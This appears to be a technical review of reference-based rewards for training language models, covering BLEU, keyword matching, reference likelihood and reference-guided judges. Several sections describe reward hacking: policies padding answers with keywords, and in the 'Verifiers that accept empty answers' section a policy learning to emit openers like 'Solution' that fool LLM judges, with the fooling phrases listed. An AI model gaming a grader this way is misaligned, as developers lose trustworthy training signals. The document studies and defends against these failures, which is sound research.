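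Agreement rose as the researchers added references, but each new reference also came from a different model. They started with Gemini and DeepSeek, then added o4-mini, Claude and Qwen-Max. Claude's reference alone gave more than 72% agreement, so using all five added at most about two points. Which model wrote the reference mattered much more, with a gap of more than 11 points between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Claude.

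Length explains some of this. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across reference authors, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length between references and answers was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that long texts accumulate unmatched n-grams, which outweigh the informative ones.

One example shows how counting shared phrases can track quality. The prompt asks for the world's population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. The answer that people preferred had a BLEU score of 0.18 and the other 0.10, partly because the better answer labelled both languages and contained the correct figure, 6.1 billion. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can be written differently. The average of BLEU and a preference model's score agreed with people more often than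 either did alone, so the two seem to measure partly different things.

### Training on BLEU

Agreement on existing answers doesn't guarantee a good reward, so Chang and colleagues also trained three models with GRPO, using BLEU as the only reward. They began with 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts and answers. People wrote 45% of the references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. For each model, the researchers kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU scores before training.

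The experiment compared training with BLEU as the reward against SFT on the same references and GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter preference model. The table gives average scores across four sets of test questions. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama received some SFT beforehand because the raw model could barely hold a conversation.

| Starting model | Before | SFT, one pass | SFT, as many updates as GRPO | BLEU | Preference model |
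|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU scored within 2.4 points of the preference model on both Qwen models and slightly outperformed it on Llama. Random rewards left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged, at 35.3, and made the smaller one worse, at 25.8, so the overlap carried useful information. One pass of SFT makes far fewer updates than GRPO, but when the two made the same number, SFT beat BLEU on both Qwen models.

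Prompt selection mattered a great deal. With 1,000 prompts and the 7B model, training on the hardest prompts gave an average of 45.3, random ones 40.7 and the easiest 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. This is probably because low overlap often means the starting model has ignored the request. For example, when asked for newspaper headlines about bio-energy, the untrained model writes about counting fruit with computer code. BLEU scores easily separate that kind of failure from a relevant answer, but when every answer in the group is relevant, they reflect only differences in wording.

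Results also depended on who wrote the references. In another set of runs with 1,000 hard prompts, training with the original Tulu references gave a score of 45.3, and combining five references per prompt gave 44.2. References from o4-mini gave 42.9, Claude 42.4, Llama 41.9, DeepSeek 41.2 and Gemini only 34.6, about the same as no training. Stronger models therefore don't always write better references for training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, but training cut the policy's answers off at 512, so the policy often couldn't match their length. This probably contributed to the poor result.

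Across five authors, an author's agreement with people correlated at only 0.34 with the score of the model trained on its references. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, and a developer would be unwise to choose references by agreement alone.

Buying references from outside models for all 50,000 prompts cost about $352, and BLEU can run up to 48 times faster than the smaller preference model.

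### What the trained models wrote

To measure factual accuracy, Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, a tool that extracts checkable claims from an answer, searches the web for each and decides whether the results support it. The final score combines the share of claims with support and whether the answer contains enough of them. The figures are for the 7B model:

| Questions | SFT | Preference model | BLEU |
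|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (current facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (detailed explanations) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

BLEU did best on two sets and tied with the preference model on the third. But VeriScore doesn't check whether an answer gets the question right. When asked how old the oldest living person is, all three models named Kane Tanaka and described her as alive in 2023, although she died in 2022. VeriScore rejected four of seven claims in the SFT model's answer, seven of 12 in the preference-trained model's and three of 19 in the BLEU-trained model's. The BLEU-trained model's answer did better largely because it added safe statements, such as that she had lived through the Second World War. One example can't explain the averages, but it shows that an answer can score higher on factuality without being more useful.

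Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models trained with BLEU and with the preference model. They had not helped set up the task and did not know which model wrote which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the preference-trained model's answer in the remaining 47.5%, so if more than 5% of all pairs were ties, that annotator chose the preference-trained model more often than the BLEU-trained one. In the 63 pairs where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The test suggests that the two models are of similar quality, but it is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

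The researchers removed the opening words "Certainly!" and "Sure!" before showing these answers to the annotators, because the trained Qwen models used them so often. After training with BLEU, 51.6% of the 3B model's answers and 27.1% of the 7B model's began with "Certainly!". Fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, and the models rarely opened that way before training. With the preference model as the reward, the most common opener was "Sure!", which began 70.6% of the 3B model's answers and 35.2% of the 7B model's. Neither pattern appeared in Llama.

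Someone who had read every reference would not have predicted this. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from Qwen's original training. Because GRPO assigns credit coarsely, the opener would have become more probable along with the rest of the answer if answers that began with "Certainly!" early in training also tended to address the request. BLEU would have done little to discourage it, since two unmatched tokens lower the score of a 200-token answer by about 1%.

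### Keywords and style checks

BLEU gives a match on "the dose is" the same credit as a match on "5 mg twice". In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to count only the words that matter. Their method, RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), uses a language model to prepare the target but not to score answers during training.

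The preparation has three steps. A language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments, first reads the question and lists the key points an answer must address. It then reads the reference and picks out keywords of at most two words for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average. Finally, it writes three to six short Python functions that check an answer's style, such as its length, number of paragraphs and use of headings or lists. It gives each function a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

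For the medicine, the key points might be how much to take, with the keyword "5 mg", and how often, with "twice" and "day". During training, the program lists the keywords for key point $m$ in the order in which they appear in the reference ($K_z^m$) and in the answer ($K_y^m$). It then finds their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of items that occurs in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

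$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\operatorname{len}\left(\operatorname{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\right)}{\max\left(\operatorname{len}(K_z^m),\ \operatorname{len}(K_y^m)\right)}$$

The style reward is the total weight of the checks that the answer passes, and the final reward is the average of the two:

$$r_s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, s_n(y), \qquad r = \frac{r_c + r_s}{2}$$

where $s_n(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ passes check $n$ and 0 otherwise.

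"The dose is 50 mg twice a day" now gets 0 for the amount and 1 for the frequency, so its content reward is 0.5. "Take 5 mg every morning and every evening" gets 1 for the amount and 0 for the frequency, which also gives 0.5. The correct paraphrase used to score lower than the overdose and now ties with it. Jiang and colleagues use three references per prompt and take the best match for each key point. If a second reference supplies "morning" and "night" for the frequency, the paraphrase's score rises to 0.75. "The dose is not 5 mg twice a day" still gets 1.

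An auditor can read and run every part of this target, but there is much more to check than with BLEU. The main experiments used 10,000 prompts, so there are 30,000 to 60,000 style functions. Small details in them matter, because a pattern that searches for "5 mg" without checking where the number starts will also match "15 mg". But the model lists the key points before it sees the reference, so a key point without keywords can show an auditor something the reference leaves out.

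Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three models. The table gives averages over five sets of open-ended tasks:

| Starting model | Before | SFT, 10,000 examples | SFT, 100,000 examples | BLEU | Preference model | RLVRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 | 26.7 | 30.5 | 23.8 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.6 | 36.3 | 38.5 | 31.6 | 37.3 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, already trained as an assistant | 40.9 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 46.3 |

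RLVRR did best on all three. It also beat a judge with a checklist, by 2.6 to 2.8 points, and a reward based on the probability that the policy gives to the reference. It led SFT by 3.2 to 4.4 points when both used the same number of examples. When SFT had ten times as much data, the lead was only 0.6 to 1.5 points, which is less convincing, although the paper calls it substantial. Preparing the data cost about $21, and scoring added 0.7% to training time, compared with 8.3% for the preference model.

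The model that writes the references matters here as well. Using Llama3-70B instead of GPT-4o-mini to write the references and prepare the keywords and checks lowered the 3B model's average from 31.1 to 28.9.

### The keyword rule that led to padding

Jiang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the reward to see which ones mattered, using the 3B model:

| Version of the reward | Average |
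|---|---|
| Full method | 31.1 |
| One reference instead of three | 30.7 |
| No style reward | 28.3 |
| Keywords chosen at random | 27.0 |
| No content reward | 18.1 |
| Share of keywords present, instead of LCS | 17.8 |

The last version changes only one rule. It gives credit for the share of keywords that appear anywhere in the answer, instead of comparing ordered lists. In training, the policy learned to write very long answers that included as many keywords as possible. The average fell by 13.3 points, to slightly below the version with no content reward. This happened even though the rule looks like a reasonable simplification and may even seem fairer to answers that present the same facts in another order.

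In the medicine example, the answer "Twice a day. Twice a day. Twice a day." contains both frequency keywords, so the simple rule gives it full marks for that point. Under the original LCS rule, the answer's keyword list has six items, the reference's has two, and their longest common subsequence has two. Dividing by the length of the longer list gives 2/6, or 0.33. The LCS rule therefore lowers the reward for repeating keywords or putting them in the wrong order.

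The style reward includes length checks, and nothing in the paper suggests that the researchers switched this reward off for this test. If a length check carries a quarter of the style weight, failing it lowers the final reward by 0.125. Padding that raises the content reward from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.2 to the final reward, so the policy still gains by padding. An auditor could do this calculation before training, but only if they thought to check for padding.

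Even with random words as keywords instead of the important ones, RLVRR scored 27.0, ahead of BLEU's 23.8. So a good part of its advantage over BLEU seems to come from the style checks and the looser matching rule rather than from choosing keywords carefully.

### Why the two studies disagree about BLEU

In the study by Chang and colleagues, training with BLEU roughly matches training with a preference model. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, BLEU's average score is 4.9 to 5.7 points below the preference model's and 2.9 to 4.7 points below that of SFT on the same number of examples. The two studies' averages use different tests and scales, but the choice of tests can't fully explain the disagreement, because the results also differ on a test both studies used, the first version of Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. In the first study, the 7B model trained with BLEU scored 29.3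 on it, and the one trained with the preference model scored 29.8. In the second, the scores were 44.1 and 53.5.

The studies also trained their models differently:

| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The 5,000 with the lowest initial BLEU, mostly writing | 10,000 chosen at random from varied sources |
| References | Nearly half by people; at most 512 tokens | All by GPT-4o-mini; the additional ones averaged 652 tokens |
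| SFT for comparison | One pass, or the same number of updates as GRPO | Three passes, with a higher learning rate |
| Preference model | An 8B model from the Skywork series | A newer 8B Skywork model, then first on a standard test |
| Learning rate for GRPO | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |

Most of the disagreement about SFT disappears when SFT gets as many updates as training with BLEU. In that comparison, Chang and colleagues also found that SFT did better on both Qwen models.

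For the preference model, the most likely explanation is the choice of prompts. In Chang and colleagues' test with 1,000 prompts, selecting prompts at random lowered BLEU's result by 4.6 points. A drop of that size would have put it at 40.7, below the 44.1 that the preference model reached on the hard prompts. The stronger preference model in the later study would widen the gap. Long references may also have hurt BLEU, as Gemini's did, although Jiang and colleagues let the policy write up to 1,024 tokens. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

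The effect also depends on the starting model. In the later study, training on BLEU greatly improved the raw Qwen models but lowered the score from 40.9 to 39.4 for the Llama model that Meta had already trained as an assistant. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) saw the same in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* when they trained assistants on two related scores, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. This fits the idea that overlap is good for teaching a model to respond to the request at all, but of little use for choosing among answers that already do.

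BLEU's advantage in factual accuracy may not carry over either. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a question asks whether Facebook changed its company name. The SFT model correctly answered that the company became Meta in 2021. The model trained on BLEU and the one trained on the preference model both gave long answers saying the name had not changed.

### Does matching a reference make answers alike?

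A request for a poem or a holiday plan has many good answers, but a reference contains only one. Training on overlap might therefore make a model's answers less creative or more alike.

On the creative tasks in one of Chang and colleagues' test sets, the 7B model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU, 67.2 with the preference model and 60.4 with one pass of SFT. In the same order, the 3B model scored 58.4, 61.5 and 54.1, and Llama scored 66.4, 63.3 and 66.8. Training with BLEU did not consistently reduce creative quality. But each score is based on one answer per prompt, so a model that wrote nearly the same good poem every time would not score lower for it.

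Jiang and colleagues tested variety more directly. They drew five answers to each prompt from the 3B models and computed Self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to score each answer against the other four. A lower score means more varied wording. RLVRR scored 24.0, the preference model 23.9 and Qwen's official assistant 23.7, so training on keywords did not noticeably narrow the wording. But Self-BLEU, like BLEU, compares only wording, so five holiday plans that all recommend Rome in different words would count as diverse.

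## Scoring answers with a language model that is given the reference

A language model can usually recognize that "5 mg every morning and every evening" means the same as "5 mg twice a day", which counting shared words cannot establish. Some developers therefore keep the reference but use a neural network in the scoring again. One approach measures the probability the policy assigns to the reference after reasoning about the question. The other has a judge model compare the answer with the reference. In both cases anyone can still read the reference, but the penalty for departing from it again depends on a network's weights.

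### The probability of the reference

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To compute a probability reward for the medicine prompt, a program keeps the policy's reasoning but replaces the answer with the reference. It then runs the policy once over the resulting text to get the probability of each reference token, given the reasoning and the reference tokens before it. Reasoning that points toward "The dose is 5 mg twice a day" makes those tokens more probable and so earns a higher reward.

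The developer must combine the token probabilities into one number. Take a four-token reference with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and suppose that the weak token then drops to 0.01:

| Combination | Formula | Weak token at 0.1 | Weak token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.073 | 0.0073 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.70 | 0.68 |
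| Log-probability | $\sum_t \ln p_t$ | −2.62 | −4.92 |

The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the policy would write exactly the reference. A tenfold drop in one token's probability cuts the product tenfold but barely changes the arithmetic mean. The same drop always lowers the log-probability by 2.30, however small the product already was, which matters for long references. If all 200 tokens of a reference have a probability of 0.9, the arithmetic and geometric means are both 0.9 and the log-probability is −21, but the product is less than one in a billion.

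A token can be improbable merely because of wording. A policy that would have started its answer with "Take" gives "The" a low probability even if it has the dose right. The arithmetic mean limits the penalty for any one improbable token, whether the cause is wording or an error that matters. Suppose the reference has eight tokens, each with a probability of 0.9. If the policy reasons differently and concludes that the dose is 50 mg, the probability of "5" might fall to 0.01 while the others stay the same. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.90 to 0.79, whereas the product would fall by a factor of 90. An auditor who reads the reference without knowing the formula can't tell how much the dose counts relative to the phrasing.

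### Short answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, used the product in a method called VeriFree. If only one string counts as correct, the product equals the average reward from checking for an exact match:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\mathbb{1}\{y = y^\ast\}\right] = \pi_\theta(y^\ast \mid x, z)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $z$ the reasoning, $y$ the policy's answer and $y^\ast$ the reference. Suppose some reasoning gives the policy a 30% chance of writing the reference. Exact matching would give a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Both methods give the same policy update on average, but VeriFree's updates are less noisy.

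The update also trains the policy to write the reference itself, as SFT does, but weights this training by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues explain why with the example of a sum whose answer is 6. If the policy's reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples", unweighted SFT would still train it to write 6 next, teaching it to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning. With the weighting, such cases have little effect.

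The VeriFree experiments used about 61,000 training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, a limit that would exclude "The dose is 5 mg twice a day". On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, training with VeriFree raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate small verifier model reached 65.9%. On smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other. VeriFree accepts only one form of each answer, so 1.6 gets no credit when the reference is 8/5. Adding equivalent forms to the training data helped slightly.

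The method of Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, uses the arithmetic mean and sets no limit on length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics, and tested it on seven sets of reasoning problems:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| Trained verifier | 52.0% |
| Rule-based matching | 52.6% |
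| RLPR | 53.6% |

With references of mixed length, replacing the arithmetic mean with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. The starting model scored 41.4%, so the choice of formula determined whether training helped or hurt.

RLPR makes two further adjustments. First, it subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning and sets any negative result to zero. The subtracted number is the same for every answer to a prompt, so under GRPO the subtraction alone would leave the advantages unchanged. The floor at zero can change them, because it gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less probable. Second, RLPR drops prompts on which the rewards hardly differ, which keeps GRPO from turning tiny differences into large updates. Removing either adjustment lowered the TheoremQA score by nearly three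 points.

### Long answers

The product is of little use for a full-page proof, so researchers working on long answers have turned to logarithms. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, introduced a method called JEPO, which samples $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for a prompt and tries to raise

$$\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y^\ast \mid x, z_i)\right)$$

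The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters. If two pieces of reasoning give the reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the average of the logarithms is −3.8, but the logarithm of the average is −1.4. The second figure is a better estimate of how likely the policy is to reach the reference by any line of reasoning, and one failed attempt lowers it less.

On test questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers. On proofs, JEPO beat SFT, as measured by the probability the trained model assigned to reference proofs. A higher probability is not evidence that the model's own proofs were valid.

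*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares the main formulas on both kinds of task. The table gives the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the reference proofs, so lower is better.

| Training | MATH problems solved | Perplexity on proofs | Length of reasoning on proofs, in tokens |
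|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Exact match | 55.9% | – | – |
| Product | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Arithmetic mean | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |
| SFT without reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |

On short answers, models trained with the log-probability and product formulas perform almost equally when they always pick the most probable token. When they sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities, the log-probability model solves 44.2% of problems and the product model solves 53.3%. A log-probability reward heavily penalizes a model that gives the right answer almost no chance, so the trained model keeps some probability on several plausible answers and samples a wrong one more often.

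On proofs, the model learned nothing when the reward was the product of the token probabilities. These rewards were tiny, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues subtracted their mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the updates were tiny too. Rewarding the log-probability or the arithmetic mean worked about as well as SFT, but the policy almost stopped reasoning. The reported lengths include formatting, so a length of five tokens means there is no reasoning at all, and training on log-probability is then effectively SFT.

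The researchers found that the untrained model gave the reference a higher probability when the reasoning was shorter, which explains why training initially pushed toward shorter reasoning. Penalizing short reasoning or strengthening the KL penalty preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. Tang and colleagues did outperform SFT on proofs with about ten times as much training, so more training may solve the problem.

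This limits what an auditor can conclude from a developer's description of its method. A developer could intend to reward any wording that gives the right dose but end up training the policy to copy the reference's exact words. An auditor could detect this change from a record of reasoning length during training, but not from the references alone.

### A scorer that changes as the policy trains

In all these methods, the policy's own probabilities determine its reward, so every update also changes the scorer. Suppose some reasoning about the medicine scores 0.2 early in training. By the end, the policy may have learned to associate the drug's name with "5 mg twice a day", and the same reasoning might score 0.6. An auditor who has only the finished model can compute the 0.6 but not the 0.2 that shaped the early update.

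Recomputing the first number requires a copy of the policy from that moment, the reasoning, and the exact way the program joined the reasoning to the reference. Zhou and colleagues found that the joining matters, since training became unstable when they cut the text at a point that changed how it divided into tokens. The VeriFree runs had 3,000 to 4,000 updates, so saving a copy at each one would take a lot of storage. Developers can log the rewards instead, which takes little storage, but then an outside auditor has to trust the log.

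A rising reward may also mean either that the policy is reasoning better or that it has memorized the references. In one VeriFree run, the average probability of the reference correlated with accuracy on MMLU-Pro at 0.82. This is encouraging, but two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly whatever the cause. A more direct check is to score the reference with and without the reasoning, as RLPR does.

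These scores don't depend on the answer the policy wrote. If the policy reasons its way to 5 mg but then writes "50 mg", it gets the same reward as if it had written "5 mg". Anyone who reads logged answers next to their rewards will find some wrong answers with high scores, and will have to read the reasoning to see why.

A developer could avoid the moving scorer by taking the probabilities from a separate model that never changes. Yu and colleagues have some evidence that this might work. They tested how well different rewards separated answers that human annotators had marked right from those marked wrong, and probabilities from a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters did better than a specially trained verifier. But they only tested the rewards on ranking existing answers, and a policy trained against a small fixed model might learn to exploit it.

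### Judges that compare answers with the reference

A judge that is given the reference can stay fixed while it scores the policy's answers. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of the judge's prompt matters. Eleven open models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, chose the better answer in each of 1,385 pairs that people had already judged. GPT-4o wrote the references. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

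Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for the judge, RefEval and RefMatch. In RefEval, the judge decides which answer follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as an effective and factually correct example, and tells the judge to check facts against it and consider how closely each answer matches it. In RefMatch, the judge's whole task is to compare similarity: "Your goal is to determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference." The prompt adds that shared words and format don't count if an answer fails to do what the user asked.

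| Prompt | Reference shown | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt from earlier work | No | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference | No | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt that adds a reference with little guidance | Yes | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | Yes | 77.7% |
| RefEval | Yes | 79.1% |

Adding a reference with little guidance gained 1.7 points over the basic prompt, and better instructions without a reference gained 1.4. RefEval, which combines a reference with instructions for using it, gained 6.8.

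An auditor might question some choices in the new prompts. For example, RefEval and RefMatch both discourage content that goes beyond the reference. If the reference has no warning about kidney disease, an answer that gives the right dose and correctly adds that warning could lose to one that gives only the dose.

Weak judges gained the most. RefEval raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 47.0% with the basic prompt to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.2% to 85.9%. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, RefEval raised its accuracy only from 86.9% to 87.6%, and RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%. A strong judge seems to gain little from a reference it could have written itself.

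References also raised the average rate at which two judges chose the same answer, from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval. This is useful for oversight because the verdict depends somewhat less on which model is judging, though two judges still disagreed on nearly one pair of answers in five.

### When the reference is weak or wrong

Shi and colleagues tested how good a reference has to be by giving Llama 3.1 70B references from weaker models. Llama's accuracy on four of the datasets was 85.6% with GPT-4o's references, 85.0% with those of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and 83.4% with those of Tulu 2 7B. The table for this experiment gives 83.2% for judging without a reference, so the weakest references were barely better than none. They helped a smaller Qwen judge more, raising its accuracy from 71.0% to 73.1%. The text gives Llama's accuracy without a reference as 80.3%,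 but that figure matches the paper's result for one especially hard dataset.

The researchers also had an expert correct some of GPT-4o's references without seeing the answers being compared. On the hard dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy with RefEval rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the expert worked on 23 cases chosen because GPT-4o had judged them wrongly, and new references could hardly lower its score. Three other judges improved by a similar amount, which is somewhat better evidence that the corrections helped.

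None of these experiments used a reference with a deliberate error. If the reference for the medicine gave the dose as 50 mg, the RefEval prompt would still describe it as factually correct. A judge might detect the error and disregard the reference, but one that followed the prompt would reward an answer that recommended an overdose. Developers could measure how often this happens by changing single facts in references they know to be right and running the judge again. This would be among the more useful tests for an auditor because it would show how far the judge's behaviour depends on the text that people can read.

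### Training with a reference-guided judge

Shi and colleagues then used RefEval to train two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 60,000 prompts. They began with SFT on references that DeepSeek-V3 generated for about $40. Each model then wrote five answers to each prompt and, given the reference, compared all ten pairs. The best and worst answers became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

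They repeated the second stage with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers: ROUGE, which measures word overlap; BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words; and ArmoRM, a preference model with 8 billion parameters. The scores come from two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which another language model compares each answer with one by GPT-4.

| Scorer in the second stage | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
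|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| Judge with RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

RefEval matched or beat the preference model on three of the four measures and trailed it slightly on the fourth. It did much better than word overlap, especially on AlpacaEval. But a judge without the reference achieved most of the same gain over SFT. Adding the reference raised scores by 2.3 to 5.6 points, and the smallest of these increases is within the margin of error. The reference helped most on coding and mathematics, where a judge can check an answer against a known solution, and had little effect on Qwen's creative writing.

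With weaker references from GPT-4o-mini, Llama scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval and 58.3 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard score is almost the same as with DeepSeek's references, but the AlpacaEval score is 28.7 points lower. Most of that loss came from SFT, since the model trained only on GPT-4o-mini's references already scored 25.2 points lower than the one trained on DeepSeek's. RefEval still beat the judge without a reference on both tests, by 1.8 and 16.6 points. Poor references seem to do more harm as training targets for SFT than as references for a judge.

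This set-up makes oversight easier because the model generates and judges all its answers before DPO begins. An auditor can therefore read the exact pairs that will be used for training, or summarize them with the tools for preference data. With GRPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training, so nobody can see the judge's verdicts on them in advance.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

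A judge that agrees with people about ordinary answers may still fail on the answers that a policy finds during training. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) noticed this when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference and the policy's answer, and output yes or no for whether the answer matched the reference. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opening, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as a match.

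An opening like this can score higher than a real attempt at a hard problem, which is usually wrong and scores 0. Once every answer in a group is "Solution" and scores 1, all the GRPO advantages are zero, and nothing trains the policy to return to real attempts.

Zhao and colleagues tested ten such empty answers on five sets of questions. The answers included a single space, a colon and the word for "solution" in other languages. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any one empty answer on any one set.

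| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, trained to check answers | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B, trained on empty answers as well | 0.1% | 2.9% |

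Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, since Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on 500 normal answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88). Zhou and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both compared their probability rewards with General-Verifier. Some of the advantage of those rewards may therefore come from a weak baseline, although neither paper reports a collapse like this one.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But banning a list of phrases would not be enough to protect them. A search for phrases with similar meanings found "mental process", which GPT-4o accepted as correct for 16.1% of grade-school mathematics problems.

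The most effective fix was training. Zhao and colleagues started from a public set of 160,000 examples of correct and incorrect answers and added 20,000 in which the answer was only the first sentence of a solution, labelled as wrong. The resulting model, Master-RM-7B, rejected almost every empty answer and agreed with people about as well as the version trained without the added examples. Most of the improvement over Qwen2.5-7B before this training came from the original 160,000 examples, but the added 20,000 dealt with the worst cases.

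Removing the question from the judge's prompt also helped. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it, finds that its own answer matches the reference, and replies yes. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer.

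Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes gave mixed results. The average rate of false acceptances fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion one. Qwen judges with 32 and 72 billion parameters made more false acceptances than those with 7 and 14 billion, which combined good accuracy with fairly few false acceptances.

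An auditor should submit blank and meaningless answers as well as plausible ones. This test takes minutes, requires no access to the policy, and would have exposed the flaw in Qwen2.5-72B before the run that collapsed.

### Training a critic to spot the reference

A developer can also train the judge during the run, using the references as examples of good answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) does this with a method called RARO. A critic receives a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and must pick the expert's. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it picks correctly, and the policy gets a reward of 1 if the critic picks the policy's answer. The critic can also choose a tie, which gives each side a partial reward that the developer sets.

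An early version showed the critic one answer at a time. With nothing to compare each answer to, the critic could only guess as the policy improved, which made the policy's rewards noisy and training unstable. Showing the critic pairs of answers and allowing it to call a tie fixed this. The same language model, with the same weights, serves as both policy and critic, and its training continues to include old answers so that it can still recognize earlier mistakes.

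RARO beat the best other method that needed no verifier by 13.7 percentage points on a number puzzle and 8.2 on mathematics problems. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. On the puzzle, it did almost as well as training with a program that checks the answers.

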